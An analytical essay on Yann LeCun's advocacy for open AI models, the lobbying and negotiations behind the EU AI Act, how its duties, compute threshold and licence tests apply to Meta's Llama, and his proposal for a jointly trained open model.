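The lobbying papers are a problem for LeCun's charge that the heads of rival companies were seeking regulatory capture, because in Brussels these companies mostly asked for fewer rules. Just before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that the EU should regulate applications, which was also LeCun's position. Microsoft told the Commission the same in March 2023. By October, Microsoft would accept rules for only the most capable models, while Google wanted negotiators to reject a special tier for advanced models. Google compared such a tier to inspecting the details of a car's production instead of crash-testing the car. The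 companies may have wanted different rules in Washington.

Even so, in mid-November LeCun answered a complaint about "big tech" by saying that the dispute was between open-source and closed AI. In a collection of his posts on Hugging Face, he puts Mistral, the German start-up Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Meta and IBM on the open side. He had some reason to see it this way, because he had just argued in public with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, over whether Llama was really open. But in July Hugging Face had asked for binding duties on foundation models, and the closed companies were lobbying against many of the duties that Meta opposed.

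### France, Germany and Italy change course

By October the negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for a small number of "very capable" models. By one estimate, about ten developers, including Meta, would have been in the top tier. On 10 November, representatives of France and Germany said they wanted the duties on foundation models removed, and Parliament's team walked out of the meeting. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that at that point he had given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

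A few days later, Mensch explained Mistral's position in a post. He wrote that the AI Act had begun as a law about product safety, which he supported, but would now regulate "the engine behind some AI applications". He compared language models to the programming language C, calling them a more abstract tool of the same kind (quoted in Willison, 2023). People can use C to write malicious software, he argued, but governments ban the malicious software rather than the language. LeCun shared the post, summarised it as "regulate products, don't regulate technology", and added that any rules for open models should at the very least not favour incumbents.

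Macron took the same line on 17 November, telling a start-up event in Paris by video message that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to AFP's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research openly, launched at the same event. It had nearly 300 million euros from backers including the French billionaires Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Schmidt was also an investor in Mistral. LeCun joined Kyutai's scientific advisory board.

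France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper the next day. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, which are short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, and a European body could check them. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code.

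The three governments reasoned, as LeCun would have, that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems". But their proposal applied to closed models as well as open ones, so GPT-4 would have benefited as much as Llama. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said Europe should regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". France had roughly returned to the Slovenian text it had deleted eighteen months earlier, with a code of conduct added.

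### The maker or the firm that applies the model

The best argument for putting the duties on firms that apply a model is that they know what they use it for. A hospital that buys a system to sort X-rays can say which errors would be dangerous and measure how often they happen. Model developers cannot test for every such use, and if the law makes them try, only the richest will be able to afford to.

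Mensch's comparison with C is less convincing. A programmer using C has to know what to write, whereas a model already contains knowledge and behaviors that its developer put there by choosing the training data and deciding which requests the model should refuse. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, made a related objection in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It said that companies such as OpenAI already treat their models as products by charging for access to them, and noted that few other products can supply instructions for making malware or spreading a pathogen.

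Bengio, Hinton and the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus argued for placing duties on developers in two open letters, which The Innovator's *The EU AI Act’s Endgame* quotes at length. The signatories said that only the developer knows the training data, the design of the safeguards and the likely weak points. If thousands of products rely on one model, a serious fault in it will appear in all of them. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on the model can add a warning label, but the developer can find the cause and correct it for every customer. The signatories estimated that the rules would affect fewer than 20 companies, each capitalised at more than 100 million dollars, while the alternative would burden thousands of smaller firms.

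That is the stronger argument for closed models. Openness weakens part of it, since a firm that downloads the weights can examine and retrain the model. The firm still can't see the training data unless the developer publishes it, so the developer's documentation is still useful. A criminal can also run the model at home, with no firm in between to check how it is used. The most sensible division of duties is probably for developers to document and test their models and for the firms that apply them to check each use, which is roughly what the open-source coalition had proposed in July.

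Bengio also argued in *Le Monde*, with Nicolas Miailhe of the think tank The Future Society and others, that European rules would help companies like Mistral because customers would see compliance as a reason to trust them. That may be true of banks and hospitals, but it was hard to persuade Mistral, which had about twenty employees and was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

Many supporters of openness rejected the three governments' paper too. In Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. They complained that the governments had abandoned a tiered compromise that already gave open-source developers much of what they wanted. The Mozilla Foundation, whose leaders had organised the joint statement a month earlier, also favoured binding but proportionate rules and said that voluntary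 commitments in the technology industry had repeatedly failed. Several of LeCun's recent allies therefore disagreed with him on the main question before the negotiators.

Public opinion also seemed to be against the three governments. Davies reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that more than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models in a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Control AI, a group that campaigns for such regulation, commissioned the poll, and few respondents probably understood the difference between a model and an application.

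### The deal of 8 December

Parliament rejected self-regulation. "We cannot close our eyes to the risks," Voss wrote in a post quoted in Meyer's (2023) *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. He noted that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which Parliament was already asking for. The Commission offered a text that dropped the phrase "foundation models" but required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring. Another meeting on 27 November made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

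The last trilogue began on 6 December and continued through the night, and a compromise leaked the next morning. Reuters reported that the law would not apply to free and open-source AI unless it was high-risk or served a banned purpose (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation*). The article named Mistral and Aleph Alpha as European companies working in open source. The same day, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a fuller account from the news site Euractiv. In that account, the compromise kept the tiers, and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations would automatically count as a systemic risk.

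Negotiators announced a deal late on 8 December. All developers of general-purpose models would have binding duties, and developers of models with systemic risk would have more. Open models below the systemic-risk threshold would be exempt from some of the documentation duties but not from those on copyright. The rules would not cover research, development and prototyping before a model's release. This exemption was a concession to the argument LeCun had made all year, although Parliament's negotiators and the July coalition had also asked for it.

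LeCun celebrated, pointing to a *Washington Post* article that said the law "gave broad exemptions" to open-source models and that Meta could be among those to benefit. Nobody outside the negotiations had a final text yet, so he was relying on the newspaper's summary.

The exemption covered most open general-purpose models but removed few duties. Its coverage was wide because very few models of any kind had used that much computing power. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) thought GPT-4 was the only one. Paul Keller, who had seen the compromise wording, called the exemption "quite limited in scope" in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023). Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* also described a blanket exemption as unlikely. LeCun was right that open models had received special treatment, but wrong if he took it to mean that the EU had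 decided not to regulate them. A much larger Llama would lose most of the benefit.

Keller's main complaint was that the exemption let open developers publish less about their models than closed developers had to, even though transparency is supposed to be the point of open source. He feared that companies would choose open licences to avoid paperwork. He would have kept the tiers, which already spared small developers, and dropped the exemption for models altogether. Creative Commons (2023), another member of the July coalition, welcomed the result but recalled that it had never sought blanket exemptions. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who had signed the executives' letter with LeCun in June, congratulated the negotiators in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) but criticised their treatment of open source.

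### Marcus and "added late in the text"

LeCun still disliked the rules that remained. In a post on X after the deal, he complained that the regulation of foundation models had been "added late in the text". Marcus called this a flagrant lie. He wrote in *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act* that the idea had come from the French government in mid-May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT.

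| Date | Text | Treatment of those who develop general-purpose AI | Time before the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific duties | 31 months |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | No duties for releasing a system, open source or not | 24 months |
| May 2022 | French draft | Duties if high-risk use is possible, open source included | 19 months |
| December 2022 | Council position | Some high-risk requirements, details left to the Commission | 12 months |
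| June 2023 | Parliament position | Duties for every foundation model, open ones included | 6 months |
| October 2023 | Trilogue proposal | Extra duties for "very capable" models | Less than 2 months |

Marcus was right about the main point, because governments had been arguing over duties for these developers for more than half of the law's history. He could have gone back further, to the Slovenian draft of November 2021, which addressed general-purpose systems, although only to leave them out.

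LeCun's supporters could answer, though weakly, that the French draft covered general-purpose "systems", with image and speech recognition as examples, and that Parliament introduced the category of foundation models only in 2023. The French definition also listed question answering and translation, and the duties applied to pre-trained models that users would go on to fine-tune, which fairly describes Llama.

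LeCun's claim is more defensible if he meant the extra duties for the most capable models, which entered the talks in the last two months. Wolters Kluwer's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* also describes the rules on general-purpose AI as additions to the law's original scope that remained in dispute until the end. His claim was still misleading, but Marcus did not show that LeCun knew it was false, so "lie" was too strong. The complaint about lateness also applies to the open-source exemption for foundation models, which LeCun liked. Parliament had expressly denied them one in June, and the one they received seems to have become public only on 7 December, the day before the deal.

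### How much LeCun influenced the result

LeCun had access to the French government through the June meeting and a seat on the generative AI committee that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up on 19 September 2023. Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth BORNE, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence* (2023) lists 15 members, including Mensch and Cédric O. Seven had signed the executives' letter, among them Anne Bouverot, one of the two chairs. Far fewer members were critics of the letter, though the committee included a trade union official and a specialist in copyright law.

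But the committee was set up to advise on France's national AI strategy, and its proposals were not due until March 2024, three months after the deal. LeCun's seat gave him regular contact with Mensch and O, and it shows that the government valued his opinion. There is no evidence that the committee decided France's position on the AI Act.

Mistral's influence is better documented. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Mistral representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, about two months after the company was founded. Mistral was also invited to dinner with Macron. Stanislas Polu, another entrepreneur invited to the Élysée, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next. In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November,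 and in its lobbying papers it asked the government to regulate applications rather than models.

Cédric O was Mistral's most direct link to the government. As a minister in 2022, he said "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from the United States. Later, as Mistral's adviser, he wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect ban European language models. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues, and some French senators criticised his role. He may have sincerely changed his mind, since ChatGPT came out between the two statements, but he also held shares in Mistral.

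The Observatory concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had a decisive influence. Its researchers also suspected that Mistral had helped American companies, because Microsoft announced a 15-million-euro investment in Mistral in February 2024 and had reportedly lobbied less towards the end of the talks. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to look into it. However, Mistral had obvious reasons of its own to oppose the rules, and the timing of the investment does not show who directed its lobbying.

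France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct without initial sanctions, but the final deal contained binding duties. For most models, these duties were still much lighter than those Parliament had passed in June, and Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final version was "perfectly manageable". GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* is therefore too harsh in describing France's attempt to weaken the law as unsuccessful. The three governments' objections carried more weight than any scientist's because the governments could put the whole law at risk by refusing to agree.

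It is less clear who secured the exemption for open models. The joint paper, as reported, contained no request for one, and the July coalition did not ask for one either. Negotiators most likely offered it to France to protect Mistral while keeping binding rules for everyone else. LeCun had spent months telling politicians and the public that open models deserved protection, which may have made the offer easier to defend. The similarity between his slogan and Macron's in November is weak evidence that he had any greater influence, because Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft and OpenAI had all used much the same argument.

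The timing of France's change of position also suggests that Mistral influenced it more than LeCun did. LeCun was just as eminent in May 2022, when the French government proposed duties that covered open-source systems. Mistral's founders started the company the following spring.

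## What the EU AI Act requires of open models, and whether Llama counts as open

The final text of the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and only partly justifies LeCun's celebration of the December 2023 deal. It does not ban publishing a model's weights, and it exempts some open developers from a fair amount of paperwork. But the exemption depends on the computing power used to train the model and on the terms of its licence. The largest version of Llama 3.1 meets neither condition, and the smaller Llama models do not meet the licence condition as the European Commission interprets it.

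### Publishing weights puts a model on the market

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. A system is something people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model like Llama is a component of it. Article 2(12), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, serve a banned purpose, or fall under Article 50, which covers matters such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The exemption would cover an open-source program that sorts holiday photographs, for example, but not one that screens job applicants.

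Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists three further exemptions. Article 25(4) covers people who publish open tools that others build into high-risk systems. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) concern general-purpose models, so those two matter for Llama.

LeCun wanted governments to regulate products but not research, and it was unclear which of the two included publishing weights. The Act exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, even if the model is free, as long as the release is part of a commercial activity. The duties fall on the developer, not the site hosting the file. Meta could therefore experiment with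 a model in its laboratories, but it became a supplier when it put the weights online.

The Commission set a rough test for which models are general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess does not qualify, however much computing power its training took.

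### What open developers still have to do

Article 53 sets out the basic duties and, in its second paragraph, the exemption for open models, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The table compares a closed model, an open model that meets the conditions for the exemption, and an open model with *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models. Closed and open models with systemic risk have the same duties.

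| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities (Article 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model (Article 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere (Article 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
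| Publish a summary of the training content (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate with the authorities (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model (Article 52) | No | No | Yes |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |
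| Protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission explains that the copyright duties still apply to open models because published weights do not show what data a developer used or whether it had the right to use them. A newspaper can download Llama and still not know whether Meta trained it on the newspaper's articles. Under its copyright policy, a developer must also respect publishers' formal reservations of rights against automated copying.

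The exemption saves less work than the table suggests. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The information about use must cover what the model can do, where it fails and what a firm needs to build it into a product. A closed developer would give its customers much of this anyway. The main saving is that the developer does not have to prepare a file for the authorities describing how it trained and tested the model. Regulators could learn things from that file that they cannot learn from the weights, so Paul Keller of Open Future had reason to complain that the exemption rewards openness with less transparency.

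### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

An open model loses the exemption if it has systemic risk. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model.

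Developers may estimate the figure in any reasonable way, within a margin of 30%. For most ordinary language models, the European Commission suggests this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters here are the model's weights. For each weight, processing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. The formula applies to dense models, which use all their weights on every token.

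Meta trained the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

- Llama 2: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- Llama 3.1: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training Llama 2 took about a twelfth of the Act's compute threshold. Llama 3.1 took nearly four times the threshold, so it would still be above it if that figure were off by 30%. Meta released this open model on 23 July 2024, nine days before the Act entered into force. In December 2023, the threshold had seemed to apply to little besides GPT-4.

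Meta also published a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Training it on the same amount of text would have taken about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, so one release can include models both above and below it.

The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to a large but not enormous training run. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second but runs at half that rate in practice. At that speed, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 23 days. Several companies can afford this, but very few universities or volunteer groups can.

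LeCun objected to compute thresholds because advances in hardware make them outdated, as when the PlayStation 2 exceeded an old export limit. Legislators partly anticipated this by requiring the Commission, in Article 51, to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, but it was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. It now covers at least one model, Llama 3.1, that is far less capable than the leading models.

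Meta could cite this decline to seek relief from the duties. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this level will rise over time. A developer whose model is above the threshold may use benchmark results to argue that the model falls short of this level. It may not argue that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

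The threshold can also miss dangerous models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the Commission does not count the compute used to train the large model. A small model that has learned a great deal this way could stay below 10²⁵. The Commission can still designate it, but someone has to notice it first. LeCun is right that compute is a crude measure, but that is a reason to test models directly, and he also resists mandatory testing.

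### Duties that are hard to meet after release

The extra duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, are the same for open and closed models. The testing duty suits open models because developers can test a model before they release its weights. OpenAI voluntarily ran a similar test on gpt-oss before release, by trying to make the model dangerous.

The other duties are harder for Meta to meet. A developer has to report serious incidents, but Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see the prompts or outputs of downloaded copies. If a gang used Llama against a hospital, Meta would probably hear about it from the police or the press. The European Commission also expects developers to keep reducing a model's risks throughout the model's life, which Meta can hardly do for copies it does not control.

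On cybersecurity, the Commission treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident that the developer must report. If an engineer at Meta leaked the weights of a systemic-risk model, the company would have to report it. Strangely, the Act would let Meta publish the same weights the next day, provided it had tested the model and dealt with the risks. The difference makes sense only if the developer has used the time before publication to find out what the model can do.

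People who adapt Llama are much better protected. The Commission normally treats them as developers of a new general-purpose model only if their changes use more than a third of the compute used in the original training. For the largest Llama 3.1, that would mean further training on about 5.2 trillion tokens. A university that fine-tunes Llama to give medical advice in Wolof will use far less, although a medical product built on the fine-tuned model may count as a high-risk system.

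This rule gives LeCun much of what he wanted for small developers, but it is a poor measure of danger because attackers can remove ordinary safeguards with far less training than the rule's threshold.

### Which licences qualify

The exemption in Article 53 is for models under a "free and open-source licence" that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute them. The European Commission interprets this strictly:

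- Anyone interested must be able to obtain the model without paying. The developer may check who they are, but not in a way that discriminates unfairly, for instance by country of origin.
- People must be able to use the model without restriction, apart from giving credit and passing it on under the same or similar terms.
- They must be free to alter it.
- They must be free to distribute it, with or without their changes.

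A developer also loses the exemption by making money from access to the model. This includes charging businesses while giving academics free access, or offering the model only on a website that carries advertisements. The developer can still sell optional support. The Commission allows developers to restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria that do not single out particular groups.

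Llama has its own licence, which Meta has revised several times. The table compares the licence's most important terms with the Commission's guidelines. The terms come from Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), its FAQ and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

| Llama term | The Commission's position | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A company with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for a licence, which Meta may refuse | Limits based on the number of users disqualify a licence | Fails |
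| Llama 2 and Llama 3 only: nobody may use the output to train other AI models | Use must be free, apart from credit and same-terms conditions | Fails |
| Nobody may use Llama to operate critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid | Proportionate safety restrictions are allowed | Arguable |
| People and companies based in the EU get no rights to the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Anyone interested must be able to obtain the model | Fails for those models |
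| Products must display "Built with Llama" and come with a copy of the licence | Credit and same-terms conditions are allowed | Probably passes |

The first term is enough to stop Llama from counting as open, because the Commission gives a limit on monthly active users as an example of a restriction that disqualifies a licence. The drafters very likely had Llama in mind. Meta also included the limit in the licence for Llama 3.1. The limit affects very few companies, because Meta counts users in the month before it releases a version, so a start-up that grows later is unaffected until the next release. But the Commission's test is whether the licence gives everyone the same freedom, and Meta withholds that freedom from its largest competitors.

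Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama or its output infringes their intellectual property also loses the licence on the day they file the case. A newspaper that used Llama to translate its articles, and then sued Meta for training on those articles, would have to stop using it. Ordinary open-source licences sometimes penalise people who sue over patents, but Meta's clause covers all intellectual property.

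Without the exemption, Meta has to prepare the full technical documentation for every Llama model that counts as general-purpose, even those trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Dropping the licence's user limit would help only the smaller models, and it would save a company of Meta's size very little. The Act therefore gives Meta no strong reason to change the licence.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the law. Meta could argue before the court that its licence gives almost everyone the rights Article 53 lists. The argument seems weak, since the article also requires the licence to be "free and open-source", and Meta calls Llama "proprietary" in its own licence.

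### The multimodal models that Europeans cannot build on

Since Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, Meta has not licensed its multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, to people who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. According to Meta's FAQ, a company based elsewhere may still build a product on these models, even with programmers in a European office, and sell it in Europe.

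An American firm can therefore sell a hospital in Lyon a Llama-based tool for reading X-rays, but a start-up in Lyon has no right to build one. This is close to the opposite of what LeCun promised. His best argument for open weights was that they free other countries from dependence on American companies, yet Meta used its licence to withhold its models from European developers. A developer in Lyon could find the files online, but few investors would back a product that broke the licence.

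The restriction, which denies Europeans rights to the models, also does little to free Meta from the Act. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, including from products meant for that market, the European Commission places the duties on whoever brings it in. But Meta expressly allows its non-European customers to bring products containing the models into the EU, so by the Commission's reasoning Meta would probably still be the responsible developer and keep most of the duties.

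### The argument over the words "open source"

Under the Act, a developer can avoid legal duties if its model is accurately described as open source. Before the Act, whether Llama fit that description was mainly a question of honest advertising. The Open Source Initiative objected to the label as soon as Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Mark Zuckerberg had announced the release with the words "open source drives innovation", which Fortune quoted alongside the license clause excluding companies with too many users.

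The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* welcomed wider access to powerful AI but said Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The organisation's definition of open source bars discrimination against people or groups and against fields of activity. The licence's user limit breaks the first rule, and Meta's list of prohibited uses breaks the second.

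The dispute grew in October 2024, when the Initiative published its separate definition for AI. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), responded that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions did not cover the complexities of current models.

Meta has a point about AI in general, because experts disagree about how much of the training data a developer should reveal. But this does not answer the objection to Llama. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* says there is no need to apply the new AI definition, because Llama 3's licences already failed the old one. The Initiative had the stronger argument, because a ban on certain users and uses is the same restriction whether it applies to code or to weights.

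The European Union exclusion in Meta's newer licences covers only the multimodal models and does not apply to people who merely use a finished product. The Initiative overstated the exclusion when it said that the licences barred everyone in the European Union from using the model.

The Initiative also asked its readers to press Zuckerberg and LeCun to change the licence. LeCun had told the Senate that he did not develop Meta's products or policies, so he may not have been able to change it, but he could have changed how he described Llama. He campaigned for open source before governments that were deciding what legal privileges it should have, and Llama, his main example, did not meet the accepted definition. Meta is more careful on its FAQ page, where it answers the question of whether Llama is open source by saying that it has a "bespoke commercial license".

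The EU's test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's AI definition. A developer who publishes the weights under a standard open-source licence, with a description of the architecture and instructions for use, can qualify without releasing the training code or describing the data in detail. The EU separately requires all developers to publish a summary of the training content. Many open-weight models could therefore meet the EU's test but not the Initiative's, though Llama meets neither.

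### The 2024 letter and the code of practice

Meta's main public complaint about European rules in 2024 was about privacy rather than open release. In September, Zuckerberg joined companies and researchers in signing an open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, which warned that inconsistent regulatory decisions would cause the EU to miss out on open models. According to Meyer (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*, the signatories wanted consistent guidance on using Europeans' public internet data to train AI. Europe's data protection law already governed this use of data, and it affects both open and closed developers.

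Llama 3.2, the first version to withhold multimodal models from Europeans, came out within a week of the letter. The timing suggests that the two were connected, though Meta gives no reason in the licence for the restriction. If so, European developers were denied an open model because of the GDPR, a privacy law from 2016, rather than the AI Act.

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act describe model providers' duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice with more detailed commitments. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models and one on safety and security for those with systemic risk. The Commission and national governments confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to comply.

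Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. On 18 July 2025, the day the Commission issued its guidelines, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He complained that the code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

Meta was entitled to refuse to sign the code, though it remains bound by every duty in the Act. A company may reasonably object if voluntary commitments go beyond the law, but refusing is a poor way to avoid uncertainty, because a company that signs knows what the European Commission will check. One that does not sign must show that it complies by some other means, such as comparing its own measures with the code point by point, and should expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission may also reduce a fine if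 a company has followed the code.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks and order them to withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore 15 million euros for any company with a turnover below 500 million. A fine of that size could ruin a small developer, although the Commission has promised a proportionate approach.

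Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This covers Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so Meta does not yet have to produce the documentation for either. Meta also will not have to retrain an old model if correcting a past mistake is impossible or disproportionately expensive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left Articles 51 and 53 unchanged, so open models keep the same exemption.

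The Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal works much better against closed developers. OpenAI could switch a model off for European users within hours, but Meta could not recall the copies of Llama 3.1 that people have already downloaded. For open models, the Commission's power to demand tests and information before release is therefore more useful than withdrawal afterwards.

### Whether the EU outlawed open models

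LeCun warned in the autumn of 2023 that open-source AI might be "regulated out of existence". He had several proposals in mind, not only the AI Act, but nothing in the final Act comes close to doing this. Developers do not need a licence to publish weights. Developers of open models have fewer duties than developers of closed models below the systemic-risk threshold, and the same duties above it. The open models that most universities and small companies can train will stay far below the threshold for some time.

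LeCun also feared, more reasonably, that rules would make open-source AI difficult without banning it. Writing a copyright policy and a summary of training data is real work for a volunteer group that assembled its data from thousands of websites. But these duties protect authors whose work a developer may have used without asking.

LeCun's fear could still come true for a very powerful model. If a developer's tests showed that a new model could help an untrained person cause an epidemic, Article 55 would require the developer to reduce that risk. Because users can remove safeguards, the only effective way might be to keep the weights private. The Act does not say how much risk is acceptable, so the Commission would have to decide. The law could then forbid an open release in practice, without mentioning open models. LeCun's rule against regulating development would prevent this, but it is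 hard to see why a government should accept the release of such a model.

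## From the UN Security Council to the Paris summit: a shared open model

While the EU was settling the duties of those who publish open models, LeCun was asking governments to help build one that no single company or country would control. He put the idea to the UN Security Council in December 2024. In the June 2026 speech that Belshaw transcribed, he said he had been promoting it for almost three years. That dates it to about the time of the Bletchley Park summit, when most of his public statements were about rules he wanted governments to avoid.

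### What LeCun asked the Security Council for

The United States held the Council's presidency that month and made the meeting one of its signature events, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, LeCun, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spoke before the member states did.

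LeCun told the UN Security Council that foundation models would be useful to everyone only if developers trained them on cultural material in every language. He said the models had to be free and open source, and data centres around the world had to train them together. He proposed two international initiatives. In the first, countries would collect cultural material, set up AI supercomputers in several regions and work out how to jointly train a "free and open universal foundation model". In the second, they would "unify the regulatory landscape" so that nothing hindered open foundation models.

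The second condition was the new one, and Llama did not meet it. Meta had chosen the training data and trained Llama in its own data centres, and others could only adapt the result. LeCun nevertheless offered Llama to the Council as his main example of success.

The two initiatives are also hard to reconcile. Governments would supply computers and archives for the universal model and then agree not to hinder it, although they usually expect some control over what they pay for. LeCun did say that foundation models "must go through rigorous testing and red-teaming", which went further than his usual call to regulate only products. But he didn't say who would test the universal model, or who could stop its release if it failed.

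Li also wanted countries to pool their resources, but in a multilateral institute that would do research and set global norms for responsible AI. Guterres asked governments to set up the scientific panel and the regular dialogue on AI governance that they had already agreed to in the UN's Global Digital Compact. His was the easiest of the three requests to carry out. LeCun's needed a great deal of money and data centres, which fall outside the Security Council's work on wars and sanctions. LeCun admitted in 2026 that his message "didn't go very far".

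### How separate data centres can train one model

Developers normally train a large model on thousands of chips in one place. Each group of chips processes different text, calculates how the weights should change and shares the result with the others before the next step. This result is about as large as the model. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 140 gigabytes a step. A connection of 10 gigabits a second between two countries would take about 112 seconds to carry it. If each step takes ten seconds to compute, the chips would be idle more than 90% of the time.

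*Distributed training* gets around this by letting each site work alone for longer:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for, say, 500 steps.
3. Each site sends back the change in its weights, but not the data.
4. A coordinator averages the changes, adds the average to the shared model and sends out the new version. The cycle then repeats.

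In the simplest version, with K sites:

new shared weights = old shared weights + (sum of the changes at all sites) ÷ K

With 500 steps between exchanges, the same connection is busy for 112 seconds in every 5,100 or so, about 2% of the time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges as they learn from different text, and the average of several good models can be worse than any one of them.

Phones already use a version of this method. *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) gives the example of face recognition, where phones train a shared model on their owners' faces and send back only the updates. LeCun's plan would involve far fewer sites, each with much more computing power, and the hardware would differ from site to site.

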